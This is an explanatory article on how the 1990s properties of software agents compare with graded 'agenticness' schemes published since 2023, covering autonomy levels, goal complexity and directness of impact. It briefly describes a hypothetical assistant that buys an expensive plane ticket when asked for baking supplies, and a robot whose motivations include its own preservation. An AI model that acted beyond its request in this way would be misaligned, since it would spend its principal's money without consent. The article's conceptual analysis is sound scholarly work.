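# Dimensions of agenticness since 2023 compared with the agent properties of the 1990s

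## The 1990s list of agent properties

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that acts in its surroundings with some independence, instead of only computing an answer when somebody runs it. The word has been used for email filters, air-traffic control software and, more recently, language models that search the web and run code. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what counts as an agent, but one definition from the 1990s has lasted longer than most. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, described an agent as a computer system with four properties, now the classic list: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness.

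Since 2023, several groups have instead rated AI systems by degree, on scales such as how complex a goal the system can pursue. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, finds that recent frameworks have converged on this graded approach, and uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system is agent-like. The old and new terms now describe the same systems, and it is not obvious which new terms are old ones renamed. Finding out requires knowing what each old term meant, including the parts of its definition.

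### Why there was a list at all

Agents were fashionable by 1995, and Wooldridge and Jennings cite a consultancy's forecast that the agent industry would be worth about $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. Yet researchers had no agreed definition of an agent. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI. The disagreement itself didn't much trouble Wooldridge and Jennings, since people can build useful software without settling their terminology. But they worried that, without discussion, "agent" might become a "noise" term, used and misused until it confused the whole field. They wrote the list to help prevent this, and it takes up only a few lines of their 38-page survey.

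A year earlier, Wooldridge and Jennings had no such list. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, a workshop version of the survey, they considered two other tests and rejected both. The first was autonomous rational action, which meant working without outside guidance while maximising some measure of performance. This was too broad, because even a transistor, the simplest electronic switch, would pass. The second was "high-level" symbolic reasoning, but this would exclude the impressive robots built by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which did none. They fell back on the idea that an agent is whatever people can most conveniently describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The 1995 article keeps that discussion but puts the four properties before it, as perhaps the most general way in which people used the word, so the list seems meant more to describe usage than to test what counts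 as an agent.

The precaution may not have worked. Bent repeats the "noise" warning thirty years later, and Wooldridge's *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026) calls "agentic AI" one of the most hyped areas of the century's most hyped technology.

### The four properties and their parts

Each property on the classic list joins two conditions, and a system can meet one without the other.

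| Property | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent works without direct intervention by humans or others | It has some kind of control over its own actions and internal state |
| Social ability | It interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans | It does so through some kind of agent communication language |
| Reactivity | It perceives its environment | It responds in good time to changes there |
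| Pro-activeness | Its behaviour aims at goals | It takes the initiative and does not merely respond |

Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with a scenario that illustrates most of this. A researcher is editing a file when a personal digital assistant, a program on the researcher's computer, asks for attention. An email has arrived saying that an important conference has accepted the researcher's paper, and the assistant has correctly predicted that the researcher will want to see it at once. Without being asked, the assistant then searches databases and other online sources for travel arrangements, and a little later presents the cheapest and most convenient options.

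The assistant shows reactivity by picking up the email and raising it immediately, and autonomy by searching the databases without guidance. It shows both parts of pro-activeness, because the search serves a goal, getting the researcher to the conference, and the assistant starts it unasked. It shows little social ability, since it deals with databases and its principal (the person it acts for) but with no other agent. A companion scenario shows more, with the assistant obtaining a technical report for its principal after an electronic discussion with other assistants. The travel assistant presents a summary but does not buy a ticket.

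The "control" half of autonomy is the harder one to interpret. Wooldridge and Jennings liken the agent to a self-contained software process that encapsulates its state, which suggests that other programs can send the agent messages but cannot directly change its data. Neither half requires an agent to choose its own goals. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) write of an agent meeting its "design objectives", which suggests that its goals come from outside and that it is independent in how it carries them out. They admit that autonomy is hard to define, and that some researchers reserve the word for systems that learn from experience.

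In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings used "social ability" in a technical sense, to mean that agents interact through an agent communication language. Their definition mentions humans only in brackets, as possible partners. They took the idea of such a language from *Software Agents*, a 1994 article by Genesereth and Ketchpel. Programs written by different people, at different times and in different programming languages, often cannot work together. In ordinary object-oriented programming, where a program consists of modules that send each other messages, the same message can mean different things to different modules. Genesereth and Ketchpel wanted a common language whose messages mean the same thing to every agent and can express logical information, goals and whole scripts.

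The demand for a timely response also goes back to earlier programs. Jennings and colleagues explain that many planning programs of the 1970s searched through possible courses of action for the best one. By the time such a program found the action that would have been best when its search began, it might be too late for that action to be useful. How quickly an agent must respond therefore depends on how fast its environment changes, so a mail sorter can take a minute over a decision, while a reactor control system must decide at once.

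Pro-activeness combines pursuing a goal with taking the initiative, and a program can easily do the first without the second. For example, a program that finds a flight on request pursues a goal but takes no initiative. The travel assistant does both, and it is striking because it takes the initiative.

### Weak and strong notions of agency

Wooldridge and Jennings use the term "weak notion of agency" for the view that any system with the four properties is an agent. The notion is weak in that it sets no conditions on how the system works inside. A process on the UNIX operating system could qualify. One of their examples is the softbot, or software robot, which acts through commands such as moving a file and perceives through commands such as listing the files in a folder.

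The strong notion keeps all four properties and adds the condition that people describe or build the system in terms they usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Anyone can say that a chess program "wants" the centre of the board, but building a system in these terms requires an engineer to write a program whose memory contains items that function as beliefs and commitments.

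Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), the main source Wooldridge and Jennings cite for the mental vocabulary, set out to do the second. It defines an agent as an entity whose state people view as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. In one example, a welding robot called Calvin refuses a request for four extra cars because the job would conflict with an earlier commitment to someone else. That commitment is part of the program's state. Shoham concedes that one can describe anything this way, even a light switch, which passes current whenever it "believes" that we want it to. The description is coherent but useless, because we already understand the switch. To justify a mental term, Shoham asks for a precise theory of it, a demonstration that the machine obeys the theory, and evidence that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing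 the machine.

The 1995 article by Wooldridge and Jennings builds the strong notion of an agent on the weak one. Shoham's definition, however, doesn't mention the four properties of the weak notion, and it can apply even to a light switch, which has no initiative. The layering is Wooldridge and Jennings's own, and it makes the literature look more orderly than it was.

Bent reads the weak and strong notions of agency as the first treatment of agenticness as a spectrum. That seems generous, because the strong notion adds a new kind of condition rather than more autonomy or reactivity, and Wooldridge and Jennings describe nothing in between. According to *Active Inference* (2026), only the weak definition survived.

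Wooldridge and Jennings also mention four further attributes that other researchers had discussed, without building them into either notion:

- Mobility is the ability to move around an electronic network.
- Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information.
- Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so that each will always try to do what others ask of it.
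- Rationality is, roughly, the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals and not to defeat them, as far as its beliefs allow.

Mobility is an ability, while the other three are assumptions a theorist makes about how agents behave. Benevolence is a strong assumption, and it would not hold in Shoham's car plant, where two people compete for Calvin's time and one refuses to give way. Jennings's *Agent Software*, a paper from the same year, leaves benevolence out of the optional attributes and adds adaptability, the ability to change behaviour as conditions change or knowledge grows. Other lists of the decade included persistence, which means the agent keeps running.

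### Properties and dimensions

A property is a feature that a system has or lacks, while a dimension is a feature that a system has to some degree, so that one can rank systems on it. Height, for example, is a dimension, and "tall enough for this ride" is a property that depends on the minimum height a fairground sets. Autonomy is also a dimension, because systems can do more or less of their work without human intervention. Whether a system is autonomous has a definite answer only after someone has decided how much of its work it must do this way.

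Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) draw no clear line between agents and other programs. An agent has "some kind of" control, uses "some kind of" communication language, and must respond in a timely way, but they don't define "timely". In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) asked whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would count as an agent under this list, a question the 1995 wording doesn't settle.

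Franklin and Graesser's own definition excludes payroll programs because their output does not normally affect what they sense later, and because they run once and then stop. The definition still counts a thermostat as an agent, which Franklin and Graesser accepted because they thought concepts about the real world always have fuzzy edges. They quote the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who saw "agent" as a tool for analysing systems rather than a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

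Franklin and Graesser also wrote that each feature of an agent "defines a dimension", but their dimensions record only whether a feature is present, while today's graded schemes record degrees. Of the nine features in their table, every agent has the first four by definition and may have or lack each of the other five, which include communication. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, but the scheme can't show that one agent communicates better than another. They did note that one could instead classify agents by the range and sensitivity of their senses, but they did not build their scheme on this.

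*Agent Software* (Jennings, 1995) already describes the classic properties partly as matters of degree. Jennings writes that agents should do the "majority" of their problem solving without direct intervention and have "a degree of control" over their actions. He also ranks agents in three classes. A "gopher" follows fixed rules, such as reminding a lecturer of a class every Monday at two. A service-performing agent carries out a well-defined task on request, such as finding a flight. A proactive agent volunteers information or services unasked. Yet the paper also calls the four properties, including pro-activeness, "necessary conditions". That seems inconsistent with counting a flight-finder that waits for a request as an agent.

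Three years later, the test had replaced the ranking. Jennings and colleagues call the four properties "the essence of agenthood" and require a single piece of software to have all of them. Thermostats fail, and so does xbiff, a small UNIX program that displays an icon when new mail arrives. Both are autonomous because they sense their environment and act on it without help, but neither is flexible, which Jennings and colleagues define as responsive, pro-active and social. They give examples of systems that qualify and systems that don't, but they don't say exactly what separates the two. Reading the classic list as a yes-or-no test is therefore partly a later habit, although the wording of the definition, which describes a system that "enjoys the following properties", encourages it.

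Recent papers still check language models against the 1990s properties. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Wooldridge, judges them to be reactive and proactive but often not social. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of language-model agents, finds them autonomous, reactive and proactive. It counts them as reactive even though writing out their reasoning delays their responses, and as proactive because they can reason and plan "when asked". Reactivity has no threshold for timeliness, so nobody can say whether the delay matters. Proactivity requires both goal-directed action and initiative, and planning when asked shows only the first.

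## Three graded schemes since 2023

Three of the graded schemes published since 2023 have four entries each, and later authors have borrowed from all three, sometimes mixing them. The entries were derived in different ways, so two with similar names may have little else in common, which matters for translation.

### Four characteristics from several disciplines

Chan, Salganik and colleagues published the earliest scheme in February 2023, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They named four characteristics and credited a system with more agency the more of these it has, particularly in combination. They declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks, because people in different fields mean different things by the word.

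- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its operators or designers give it, without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
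- Long-term planning is the degree to which designers have built or trained a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, in order to reach a goal, or to make predictions about the distant future.

Their example is compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks on related works, reads the papers, looks through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would look through related work on the internet by itself, as WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that could browse the web, already did to some extent. This would spare the user the work of picking out the relevant papers, but also take away their control over which papers are picked.

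This one comparison is meant to illustrate all four characteristics, but it illustrates some more clearly than others. Underspecification is the clearest, because the user supplies a topic but no method. The system also plans in a sense, since it makes a chain of decisions in which the papers it has already found affect where it looks next. Directness of impact is harder to see. The system visits websites without a human intermediary, but reading them barely changes the world. It is also unclear what quantifiable objective a literature review would have.

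The scheme draws partly on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal hands tasks to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), pursues goals that may be far off (long-term planning), and is not told how to do the job (underspecification). The principal and agent also have different incentives and information.

The scheme also draws on AI research. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action expected to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and its prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues find goal-directedness and underspecification in this definition, but they leave out rationality. They also draw on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards as it interacts with its surroundings, and they discuss agency in philosophy, psychology and sociology. None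 of these fields determined the four entries. For example, the psychological accounts include self-control and communication with others, but the scheme includes neither. Chan and colleagues also omit autonomy, which they think combines several things worth separating.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used the word "underspecification" for a flaw in how people train models. In their sense, a training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Those models may still behave very differently in real use. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences even between models whose training differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary starting number.

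Chan and colleagues cite this work, but they use underspecification to mean a finished system's ability to reach a goal when the instructions leave the method open. Both uses involve a problem with many acceptable solutions. The name is confusing for a dimension because it sounds like a fault in the request rather than an ability of the system.

### One sentence in four parts

OpenAI published the next scheme in December 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines agenticness as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". It then treats each phrase of the definition as a separate component and gives an example of each.

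| Phrase | Component | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "complex goals" | Goal complexity | How challenging the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve | A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law rates higher than a classifier that only labels the same questions as "law" or "programming" |
| "complex environments" | Environmental complexity | How complex the environments are in which the system can achieve the goal | A system that plays any board game expertly rates higher than one that plays only chess |
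| "adaptably" | Adaptability | How well the system adapts and reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances | Human customer-service staff rate higher than automated systems that follow fixed rules, because people can deal with unprecedented requests |
| "limited direct supervision" | Independent execution | How far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision | A car capable of level 3 autonomous driving, which can drive itself under certain circumstances, rates higher than a car that a human must operate continuously |

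Under these definitions, an environment is more complex if it spans several domains, involves several parties with a stake in the outcome, requires work over a long period, or calls for several outside tools. A goal can include target levels of reliability, speed and safety, so delivering a parcel by noon would be a more complex goal than delivering it eventually.

Breaking up a sentence gives one component per phrase, but the components may not be independent. A program that plays every board game well copes with more environments than a chess program, but it also achieves more goals, so it should rate higher on goal complexity too. Long time horizons are also hard to classify, since Chan and colleagues treat them as part of how the system plans, while Shavit and colleagues treat them as a feature of its environment.

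An unreliable system can rate high on directness of impact in the earlier scheme but low on independent execution in the later one, although the two dimensions look similar and Bent pairs them as terms for autonomous goal achievement. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The purchase affects the world with no human in between, so its impact is highly direct. But independent execution requires a system to achieve its goals reliably, and this assistant bought the wrong thing.

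Agenticness, as Shavit and colleagues define it, does not require consciousness, self-motivation, a human-like manner or a physical body. They generally assume that humans set the goals. They see no clear line between "agents" and systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A rating applies to the whole system, including its tools, because developers can make the same model more agentic by adding to the system around it. For example, the ability to run code helps with independent execution, and web browsing helps with adaptability.

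### What seven definitions have in common

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, started from seven existing definitions. Three are older: Russell and Norvig's from 1995, Franklin and Graesser's, and Wooldridge's from 1999, in which an agent is a computer system capable of autonomous action in some environment to meet its design objectives. Three more come from 2023 and 2024 papers on agents that run on language models. The seventh, from the white paper by Shavit and colleagues, is about taking actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period. It is a different sentence from the one Shavit and colleagues divided into four parts. The seven include neither the scheme of Chan and colleagues nor the classic list.

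Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then asked what unifies these definitions, and settled on four dimensions:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. A Waymo self-driving car, which chooses its route and avoids obstacles by itself, has more of it than ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot that needs a person to start each task and verify the output.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. A financial program that executes trades worth millions of dollars has more of it than one that can only recommend trades.
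- Goal complexity is about how complex a goal the agent can form or pursue. Turning off a light switch is a simpler goal than finding a suitable life partner or selecting the correct interest rate for a national economy.
- Generality is the ability to work effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. An agent that has mastered a set of related board games has more of it than an agent that has mastered only one.

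Of these dimensions, efficacy is arguably the most common in the seven definitions, since almost all of them describe something that acts on its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call autonomy a key property of every definition, but Russell and Norvig's definition mentions only perceiving an environment and acting on it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat would meet that definition.

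Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include goal complexity based on their own argument that more capable agents can form or pursue more complex goals. It seems reasonable to measure, but none of the seven definitions requires goals to be complex. Russell and Norvig's doesn't mention goals, while the other six mention a goal, a task or a plan in some form.

Generality has the weakest claim to be a dimension of agenticness, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that it isn't an explicit feature of every definition. They justify including it partly by researchers' long-standing interest in general AI. They also associate high generality with the OpenAI white paper's remark that nobody has specified an agentic system's behaviour in advance. This looks like a mistake, because unspecified behaviour is closer to underspecification than to generality. For example, the designers of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat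 the champion Lee Sedol, did not specify its moves, and one move confused human onlookers. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo's generality as low because it only plays Go.

The four dimensions are therefore more a selection from earlier definitions, with some additions, than a common core. Kapoor and colleagues also drew on existing definitions instead of writing a new one, but made a different selection. They grouped the factors that make a system more agentic under those definitions into three clusters: the environment and goals, the user interface and supervision, and the design of the system. The design cluster includes whether the system uses tools and whether a language model decides which step comes next. None of the three schemes has a separate entry for system design.

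### Two meanings of "goal complexity"

The three schemes have twelve entries in total but only eleven names, because "goal complexity" appears twice with different meanings.

The most obvious difference is where the schemes count the range of goals a system can achieve. Shavit and colleagues' OpenAI definition includes it in goal complexity, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 scheme moves it to generality. Suppose a program that translates letters learns to translate contracts, poems and menus, none of which is harder than the letters. Its goal complexity rises under the OpenAI definition but stays the same in the 2025 scheme, where any credit for the new tasks goes to generality.

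The definitions also differ on what makes a single goal complex. OpenAI's definition uses how challenging the goal would be for a human. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look mainly at the goal's structure, which they compare to a maze. In their scheme, a goal is more complex if it takes more steps, offers more choices at each step, or requires some actions to happen in parallel. Subgoals, trade-offs between several aims, and constraints on how to reach the goal also make it more complex.

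The schemes can give AlphaGo very different ratings. Beating a world champion at Go is extremely challenging for a human, so AlphaGo should rate very high on difficulty under the OpenAI definition. It should rate very low on range, and Shavit and colleagues give no rule for combining the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a fairly low goal complexity because it pursues one unified goal, winning, through a complex sequence of actions. They also suggest a measure that compares the length of the tasks a system completes with the effort a human would need. Using it would narrow the gap, but they don't base this rating on it.

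The OpenAI definition is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the same white paper. Shavit and colleagues state that agenticness is conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, although greater generality may "unlock" the ability to act as an agent. Yet one of their four components includes the range of goals a system can achieve, which is hard to distinguish from generality. Their example doesn't clarify the difference, because the question-answering system and the text classifier both deal with law and programming and differ mostly in how hard the work is. The board-game program would be a better example of range, but they use it to illustrate environmental complexity.

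Later authors have given "goal complexity" more meanings. Bent treats "goal complexity" in the OpenAI scheme and "long-term planning" in the earlier one as two ways to capture the ability to handle complex, long-term objectives. But a system that answered a difficult legal question in one go would count towards goal complexity without any long-term plan. Bent's paper calls one dimension of its own scheme "goal complexity" in some places and "goal-directed behavior" in others. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, kept only the second name, for the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, gives another meaning, that engineers build the system to target definite complex goals.

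Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined two of the schemes in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products. Their "goal complexity" means pursuing high-level objectives, such as "make money", through long-term planning, subgoals and decisions that depend on one another over time. The subgoals match the 2025 scheme, but the planning and the dependent decisions come almost word for word from the 2023 definition of long-term planning. In practice, they require that an agent can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself from a high-level task, without step-by-step instructions. Their "generality" is also a mixture, covering both adapting to new tasks and handling under-specified instructions.

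Other terms have shifted in the same way. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) adopts the OpenAI components but calls independent execution "autonomy", and illustrates agenticness with the literature review from the 2023 scheme. A reader who meets one of these terms in a recent paper therefore has to check which definition the paper uses, even if it cites a source.

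### Numbered levels

Of the three schemes, only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's has numbered levels. Each of its dimensions runs from 0 to 5, so A.3, for example, stands for intermediate autonomy. They adapted the autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars. The OpenAI white paper by Shavit and colleagues mentions a "level 3" car, but that number refers only to the car's driving automation.

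Bent's scheme has three levels: threshold, intermediate and advanced. They apply only to systems that already meet Bent's minimum requirements for an agent, which are a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and some lasting representation of the state of the environment.

A scheme without levels lets readers compare systems but gives no fixed points. Several of the same researchers later described the low end of the scale in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper places image classifiers and text-to-image models there because they only aid human decisions or produce outputs without acting in the world. This still doesn't establish how much agency is enough for any given purpose.

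In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics from 2023 to choose systems for a public database. The scheme had no cut-off, so they excluded systems whose agency was not meaningfully higher than that of ChatGPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's chatbot from 2024. The database ended up with 67 systems. A cut-off based on a product is easy to understand, but it goes out of date along with the product.

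For the next edition of the index, Staufer and colleagues used a cut-off from the 2025 scheme. Every system had to have at least intermediate autonomy and pass tests for goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. Used this way, the graded dimensions were much like the yes-or-no properties of the classic list, though with more explicit thresholds. Level numbers also differ between scales. Staufer and colleagues equate level 3 on the Kasirzadeh and Gabriel autonomy scale with level 2 on a scale that classifies agents by the role left to the user.

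The levels rank systems but don't measure the distance between them, so a system at A.4 is not twice as autonomous as one at A.2. None of the three schemes has a rule for adding up the dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report a system's four levels side by side as an agentic profile, and it may not be possible to rank one profile above another overall. For example, they place the Waymo car higher for autonomy but lower for generality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic that they assessed with its tools switched on.

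## Matching old terms with new, starting with autonomy

"Autonomy" is the only one of the four words on the classic list that also names a dimension in any of the three graded schemes. In *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter, Wooldridge wrote that researchers generally agreed that autonomy was central to agency, but on little else. The shared word is not much help in matching the old terms with the new, because researchers defined autonomy in at least three ways in 1995 alone, and the newer schemes have spread one of those meanings over several terms.

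### A procedure for comparing terms

The same five steps work for any pair of terms, one from the classic list and one from a graded scheme.

1. Turn both definitions into questions about a system. If a definition joins two conditions, as each one on the classic list does, write a separate question for each.
2. Look for a system that passes one question and fails the other, then try it the other way round. The newer terms are matters of degree, so "passing" has to mean scoring high enough that nobody would quibble. One clear case shows that two terms differ. Finding none only suggests that they match, since someone may think of a case later.
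3. Choose a verdict. If nothing separates the terms, the verdict is "kept" when the word is the same and "renamed" when it isn't. It is "narrowed" if the new term covers only some of the systems that the old one did, and "split" if parts of the old term now belong to different new terms. An old question with no successor counts as "dropped", and a new question with no ancestor as "added".
4. Check whether each question concerns the model, the product or the deployment. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains a model, the deployer who builds a product on it by adding tools and an interface, and the user who gives the product a goal. Each of them can change how the system scores.
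5. Compare the result with what the authors of the scheme say about the old term. They know what they meant, but readers have to apply the definition they wrote, so any disagreement is worth recording.

A bare language model can't delete a file, but the same model can if it runs in a product with access to the user's computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the agentic profile of one underlying model may vary greatly with its environment and tools. Applying one term to the bare model and the other to the product therefore shows nothing about how the terms compare.

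Under the 1995 definition, an autonomous system works without direct intervention by humans or others and has some kind of control over its own actions and internal state. The newer terms all derive from the first condition.

### Working without intervention

Independent execution, from the OpenAI white paper, is how reliably a system can achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. Wooldridge's example of a thermostat shows how this differs from the 1995 criterion for autonomy. The thermostat switches the heating on without help when a room is too cold, but if someone has left the door open, the heating may have no effect. In that case, the thermostat still meets the 1995 criterion because it works without intervention, but it fails to achieve its goal.

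The old and new terms also treat supervision differently. Suppose a car steers itself along a motorway while the driver watches the road, ready to grab the wheel. If the driver never touches it, the car passes the old test of acting without intervention for that journey, but does less well on the new test of acting without supervision.

A system can also rate high on independent execution without being autonomous in the 1995 sense, so the newer term is not simply a narrower version of the older one. The 1995 definition excludes direct intervention by "humans or others", while Shavit and colleagues mention only humans. Suppose one program books hotels while a second program dictates every click. If the bookings succeed without human involvement, the booking program should rate high on independent execution, but it doesn't meet the 1995 definition because another program intervenes at every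 step. Someone who treats the two programs as one product won't notice the difference, which is a reason to decide what "the system" is before scoring it.

Directness of impact concerns whether a human stands between a system's action and its effect on the world. The travel assistant that Wooldridge and Jennings imagine has a good deal of autonomy but little direct impact, because it searches for flights without guidance but the researcher still has to buy the ticket. In contrast, a command that deletes a file the moment a user types it has direct impact but little autonomy, because the user decides on every action.

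This second case is less clear than the first because of how Chan and colleagues word their definition. It refers to effects "without mediation or intervention by a human", which they explain as having no human in the loop. A user who types each command is arguably in the loop. The definition doesn't distinguish a person who decides what the system will do from a person who carries out what it recommends. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, a person who directs the system lowers its autonomy, while a person who has to carry out its recommendations lowers its efficacy.

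Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count direction from another AI system as external, so the hotel-booking program would score low on autonomy. The table shows their six levels next to the driving levels they adapted.

| Level of autonomy | What the system can do | Driving level with the same number |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | It depends entirely on its principal and acts only as the principal dictates | The driver does all the driving |
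| A.1, restricted | It does a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees the others | One automated system assists the driver |
| A.2, partial | It does a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control at any time | The car combines automated functions, and the driver stays engaged |
| A.3, intermediate | It does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | The car handles all driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control |
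| A.4, high | It does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight outside them | The car does all driving under specific conditions, with no need for the driver to intervene |
| A.5, full | It does all tasks without oversight or control | The car does all driving under all conditions, with no driver |

The two columns don't line up exactly, and the mismatch is worst in the middle. A level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions, which sounds like A.4, but its driver must be ready to take control, which is the requirement at A.2. The driving scale has nothing like the input for critical decisions at A.3, which is closer to an employee checking with a manager, so the matching numbers don't make a level 3 car an A.3 agent.

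A bigger difficulty is the word "tasks". Driving is a fairly fixed set of tasks, so "most" and "all" have a clear meaning for a car. But a thermostat has one task and does it without oversight. Under the level descriptions, it could be at A.1, because it automates a single task, or at A.5, because that task is all it has to do. The sensible remedy is to write down the job first, for example everything a human travel agent does, and then ask how much of it the system can do alone.

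Attitudes to autonomy have also changed. In 1995, a system needed autonomy to count as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that A.5 is not a desirable goal, because the principal loses control. They make an exception only for a system whose effects are wholly contained and whose capabilities are significantly limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

Autonomy is classed as "split" because its older meaning, freedom from intervention, is now covered by independent execution and partly by directness of impact. Independent execution also includes reliable success, while directness of impact is mostly about something else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel kept the word "autonomy" but used it for how much a system works alone, rather than whether it does.

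### The factory robot

Chan and colleagues write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, with some overlap with their other three characteristics. This match is defensible because both definitions mention intervention, but the travel assistant example shows that it is loose. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, using the factory robot as their example.

Chan and colleagues follow the roboticist George Bekey in defining autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period ...". By this standard, many factory robots are highly autonomous. But they work strictly inside a factory, and their actions affect only the intended outcome, such as the product they are making. Chan and colleagues conclude that these robots "are autonomous but do not have agency".

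This doesn't follow very well from their own scheme. When a robot welds a car door, no human intervenes between its action and the weld, so its directness of impact is high. It arguably also acts as if designed for a measurable objective. With two of the four characteristics, the robot should have at least some agency.

A conventional factory robot lacks underspecification, because engineers have specified its movements, and it also lacks long-term planning. Those would be good reasons to rate its agency low. Chan and colleagues instead cite the narrow reach of its actions, which isn't one of their four characteristics. The phrase "do not have agency" is also odd, because they decline to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks.

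In 1998, Jennings and colleagues had likewise called thermostats and the mail alert xbiff autonomous but not agents. A year later, Wooldridge, one of those colleagues, counted both as agents and required flexibility only of "intelligent agents". He still held the same view of what a thermostat does and still considered it autonomous.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, reached the opposite of the 2023 conclusion. They define an agent as any object that serves a goal, including somebody else's goal. A cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, and just an object again when it serves no purpose. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull is therefore an agent, but it is autonomous only if it generates its own goals.

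Those goals come from what Luck and d'Inverno call motivations, which are preferences that don't describe any particular state of the world. Greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce. Their autonomous robot fits tyres to cars on a production line, and its motivations concern its power supply and its own preservation as well as its work. When its power runs low, it may adopt the goal of recharging, and when it is close to overheating, it may decide to pause. They treat autonomy as absolute, so a system either has it or doesn't.

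By Chan and colleagues' definitions, a robot that welds to a fixed program is autonomous but not an agent, while by Luck and d'Inverno's it is an agent but not autonomous. Both groups describe the robot's behaviour in much the same way but disagree about what the two words mean.

None of the three graded schemes has a separate dimension for generating one's own goals. Shavit and colleagues set aside "fully-autonomous systems that set their own goals", a use of "autonomous" close to Luck and d'Inverno's. At A.5, however, "full autonomy" means only that a system can do all its tasks without oversight, even if someone else chose them.

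### The power to refuse

The other half of the 1995 definition, an agent's control over its own actions and internal state, is harder to find in the newer schemes. Wooldridge explained why this control matters by comparing agents with objects, the modules of an object-oriented program.

An object controls its own internal state, in the sense that a programmer can make its data private so that other objects cannot access it directly. It does not control its behaviour, however. A programmer has to make some of an object's methods, the operations it can perform, public so that the rest of the program can use them. Any other object can then call a public method at any time, and the object that receives the call has to run it.

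An agent decides whether to carry out a request, whereas an ordinary object leaves that decision to the caller. Wooldridge repeats a slogan he had heard for this difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." For example, if a calendar is an ordinary object with a public method for adding meetings, every program that calls the method gets its meeting. If the calendar is an agent, other programs can only request a meeting, and it may refuse because its owner keeps Fridays free.

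The difference matters mainly when different organisations build the agents, because one agent may ask for something that is against another's interests. When one team designs the whole program, it can give all the objects a common goal. Wooldridge concedes that a programmer can write the decision about whether to grant a request into an object's methods, but says the standard object model doesn't include it.

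The 1995 article by Wooldridge and Jennings is vaguer about control, but it lists benevolence (always trying to do what others ask) separately from autonomy. There would be little point in listing it separately if autonomous agents always complied.

A system could score high on the newer questions and low on this one, or the reverse. An agent that books deliveries could obey every message from anybody and still reach A.4, as long as it needed no help with its work. A chatbot that declines dangerous requests but does nothing until someone types a message has some power to refuse, yet scores low on independent execution and on the autonomy scale. The verdict on this half of autonomy is "dropped", because none of the dimensions in the three schemes covers the power to refuse or an agent's control over its own internal state.

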